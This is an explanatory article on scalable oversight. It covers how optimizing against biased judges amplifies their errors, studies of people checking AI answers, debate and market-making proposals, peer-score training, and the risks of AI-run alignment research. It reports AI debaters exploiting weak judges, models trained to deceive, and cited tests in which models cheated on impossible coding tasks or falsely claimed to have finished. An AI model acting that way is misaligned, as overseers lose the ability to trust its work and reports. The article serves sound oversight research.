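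A stronger model can also recognize the subtle faults, and could give the five bad programs that the reviewers misjudged a 0% chance of being correct. But training on their labels still rewards it for predicting 100%. More labels from the same reviewers would not correct this mismatch, and testing the model on their held-out judgments would not reveal it.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the problem of training a model on ratings from people who have less expertise than it does. The raters' biases, limited attention and reasoning flaws can put systematic error into the training. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise such models anyway.

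### How optimization finds the judges' errors

A bias that does little harm in a fixed dataset can become serious when a system is optimized against it. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a convincing error that makes judges prefer them to any correct answer. A reward model trained on the judges' choices learns the same preference. If the chatbot writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the error becomes much more common:

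| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer contains the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and an audit of ordinary answers would find the problem in only one case in 100.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If the error adds 3 to an answer's score, the best chatbot under the penalty described in the previous section makes the error 17% of the time when β = 1 and 80% of the time when β = 0.5.

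*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers trained AI systems to argue about mathematics problems in front of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the systems also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Checking a model that is usually right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how well people check an AI system that they know is right most of the time. The AI system answered about 75% of the questions correctly. These were two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language.

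In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Before the discussion, half read arguments that the model had written for both answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Ten more people did the research without AI help.

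| Experiment | Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Participants' first guesses | 55% |
| First | After talking with GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| First | After reading both arguments and talking with GPT-3.5 | 73% |
| First | GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| Main | GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| Main | The same, with GPT-4's research questions | 73% |
| Main | Online research only | 73% |
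| Main | GPT-4 alone | 75% |

No group did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model. Reading both arguments helped people when GPT-3.5 was wrong. But Recchia and colleagues also found that it made people's probability labels worse overall, by 14% on the Brier score, probably because they had less confidence in a model that was right three times in four.

In the main experiment, participants stated a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing their research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Several explained that they concluded the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

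Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what people already believe. A small increase in confidence would have been reasonable. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer one time in ten, finding no contradiction raises that chance to 77%. A larger increase would require a stronger check, and the checks here were often weak. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

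Using the participants' final probabilities as labels would therefore make a model more confident in some of its own mistakes. The ten people without AI help were about as accurate on average, and their errors did not come from the model. Their individual accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%, so a developer with some resolved questions could select the best of them.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On a test of general knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

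This strategy can produce a large gain without catching any of the model's errors. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only indirect evidence for this explanation, since people may have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from a reading test in which people had no time to finish the story.

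Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. Their models also date from 2023.

### Debate when judges make systematic errors

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The judge does not have to check the whole answer. For example, if the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, they can narrow the dispute to one half of the list, then to a quarter, and after ten steps the judge only has to check one number.

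The method depends on the judge being right about that last step. If people share a systematic error, a dishonest debater can steer the argument toward a question they all get wrong.

The AI Security Institute has explored a version of debate that could tolerate some of these errors. It assumes "not too many errors in unknown places", meaning that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, without anyone needing to know which ones.

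One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may choose a set of questions covering no more than a share ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold under any errors of that size.

For example, if Alice's case that a drug is safe depends entirely on how people read one kind of chart, Bob can replace their readings. If blood tests support the same conclusion and Bob's limit does not cover both kinds of evidence, Alice can still win. Bob's set of questions may be too large to write down, so a saved copy of Bob decides whether each question is in it. Sampling questions from μ then shows whether he has stayed within his limit.

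The choice of μ is a problem because people might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could learn to argue mostly about that 1%. Narrow topics are also a problem. If ε is 1% and all the questions relevant to a dispute make up 0.1% of μ, Bob can replace every relevant answer, and Alice may be unable to prove a true claim.

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure ε without knowing the true answers. A larger team of experts with more time could recheck a random sample. If they found no errors in 299 questions, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%, but only if the team's own judgments were right. Another option is to raise ε until debates no longer settle useful questions, then lower it slightly. This shows how much error the method can tolerate in practice, but not how much error people make.

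### Predicting a judge's belief after argument

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes using as the label the probability that a person, the judge, gives after reading the arguments. One model, the predictor, estimates what that probability will be. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument and is rewarded for changing the estimate as much as possible. The predictor revises its estimate, and the process repeats until the estimate settles. The judge then reads all the arguments and states a probability. Training penalizes the predictor for the distance between its estimates and that probability.

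Suppose the predictor first estimates that an engineer will give a bridge design a 70% chance of being safe. The adversary points out a weak support, and the estimate falls to 20%. The adversary then notes that a second support can carry the load, and the estimate rises to 60%, where it is stable because no further argument can move it. If the engineer also says 60% after reading both arguments, the predictor learns to answer 60% from the start. Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker, a trader who sets the prices at which others buy and sell.

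This method could correct errors that judges make because they have not heard a relevant argument. Errors that the arguments don't correct remain in the label, and Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. The estimate may also keep changing indefinitely if there is always another argument that would change the judge's mind.

Another objection is that the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time would need about 1,000 arguments to sum 1,024 numbers, while a debate would take ten steps. The arguments could be shorter if they cited the predictor's own answers for parts of the list, but then the judge would have to trust answers that nobody has checked.

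*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) tested a simplified version without human judges or training. The same language model played both roles, and the paper compared its first answer with its last on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 10, depending on the family of models and the questions. These results show that a model can improve its answers by arguing with itself, but the paper did not test whether a model can predict what a person would believe after hearing the arguments, or whether that belief would be right.

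### Peer scores as a training reward

Developers can also reward language models for how well their answers predict other models' answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues use a small "expert" model to calculate the score. If the expert gives model B's answer a 1% probability, then 4% after reading model A's answer, model A scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low ones, without using correct answers as labels. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on peer scores also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

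As with peer scoring, an error that most of the systems share can score well under this method. In one test with four systems, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. A smaller expert model was harder to mislead. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.66 in science and mathematics and 0.33 elsewhere, though it was close to zero in the humanities and negative for general knowledge.

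Peer scores are also a poor choice when a capable judge is available. With a 7-billion-parameter expert model, an individual answer's peer score had a correlation of −0.16 with its correctness, compared with 0.24 when a model of that size judged the answers directly.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to three small models that had not been trained to deceive, in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. The models answer a mathematics problem in turn. The last model sees the others' answers before giving its own, which is then used as the reference for scoring the others. Training raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three tests.

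The reason for the gain is unclear. The published formula trains each earlier model on its own answer, most strongly when that answer poorly predicts the reference answer. The models take turns going last, and the last model trains on the reference answer itself, which may explain some of the gain.

### Errors in automated alignment research

Some proposals for making very capable AI systems safe rely on AI systems to do much of the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. It would end with an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers cannot safely wait for the outcome to check this estimate, because a wrong assessment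 could lead them to release a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, give four main reasons why people would miss errors in this research more often than in human research:

- **Optimization.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** AI systems make errors that people would not think to look for. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test", which tells the system under examination that it is being tested.
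- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** A safety argument for a very capable system may use concepts that people cannot follow.
- **Correlated work.** AI researchers that share weights, training data and training methods tend to make the same errors.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from earlier in 2026 as evidence that current systems produce misleading work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. Developers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues note that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their prediction that undetected errors will become more common is harder to test.

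Correct research can also lead to a wrong assessment if the people or systems combining it misjudge how the evidence is related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is safe but share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose the odds of safety start out even and each paper alone would double them. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds by 1,024, leaving a 0.1% chance that the system is unsafe. If all ten only repeat the same evidence, the odds double once and the chance that the system is unsafe is 33%.

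This is the same mistake as treating ten doctors who read one scan as ten separate sources of evidence. Relying on a few key papers would make the links between them easier to examine, but if an AI system chooses the papers, developers must trust its judgment.

### Reasons for optimism

Debate can help people judge subjects they know little about. Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technical developments that few of them knew well, grouping them so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer did not help. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more reliable. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

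An accuracy of 57.6% is only a little better than guessing, but it could still be useful if the errors were random. If each judge had an independent 58% chance of being right, the majority of 101 judges would be right about 95% of the time. Shared errors would limit this gain.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with a critic arguing for or against each solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than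 the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, so a full debate may be unnecessary. Before relying on a critic, developers can use problems with known answers to test whether it is better than the judge. Debaters may not need to oppose each other either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak AI judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons when two stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when the two models debated.

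Breaking a task into parts can also help, even if some parts still require judgment. A person who cannot assess a long safety report may be able to check whether one experiment supports one of its claims. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they are concerned about recombining the parts, because most existing methods do not account for correlated uncertainty among them.

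Finally, a model may learn from tasks that people can check and apply what it learns to tasks they cannot. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Collin Burns and colleagues showing that labels from a weak model can bring out abilities in a stronger one. The stronger model therefore need not copy all of its supervisor's errors, although training that rewards matching the labels exactly pushes it to copy them.

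Developers can test this kind of generalization by treating some checkable tasks as if nobody could check them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that specialists can judge but other people cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. For forecasting, a developer could train a model on the outcomes of economic and political questions and test it on medical ones. Good results would support using the model on medical questions that will never resolve, but the developer would still have to assume that those questions resemble the ones in the test.
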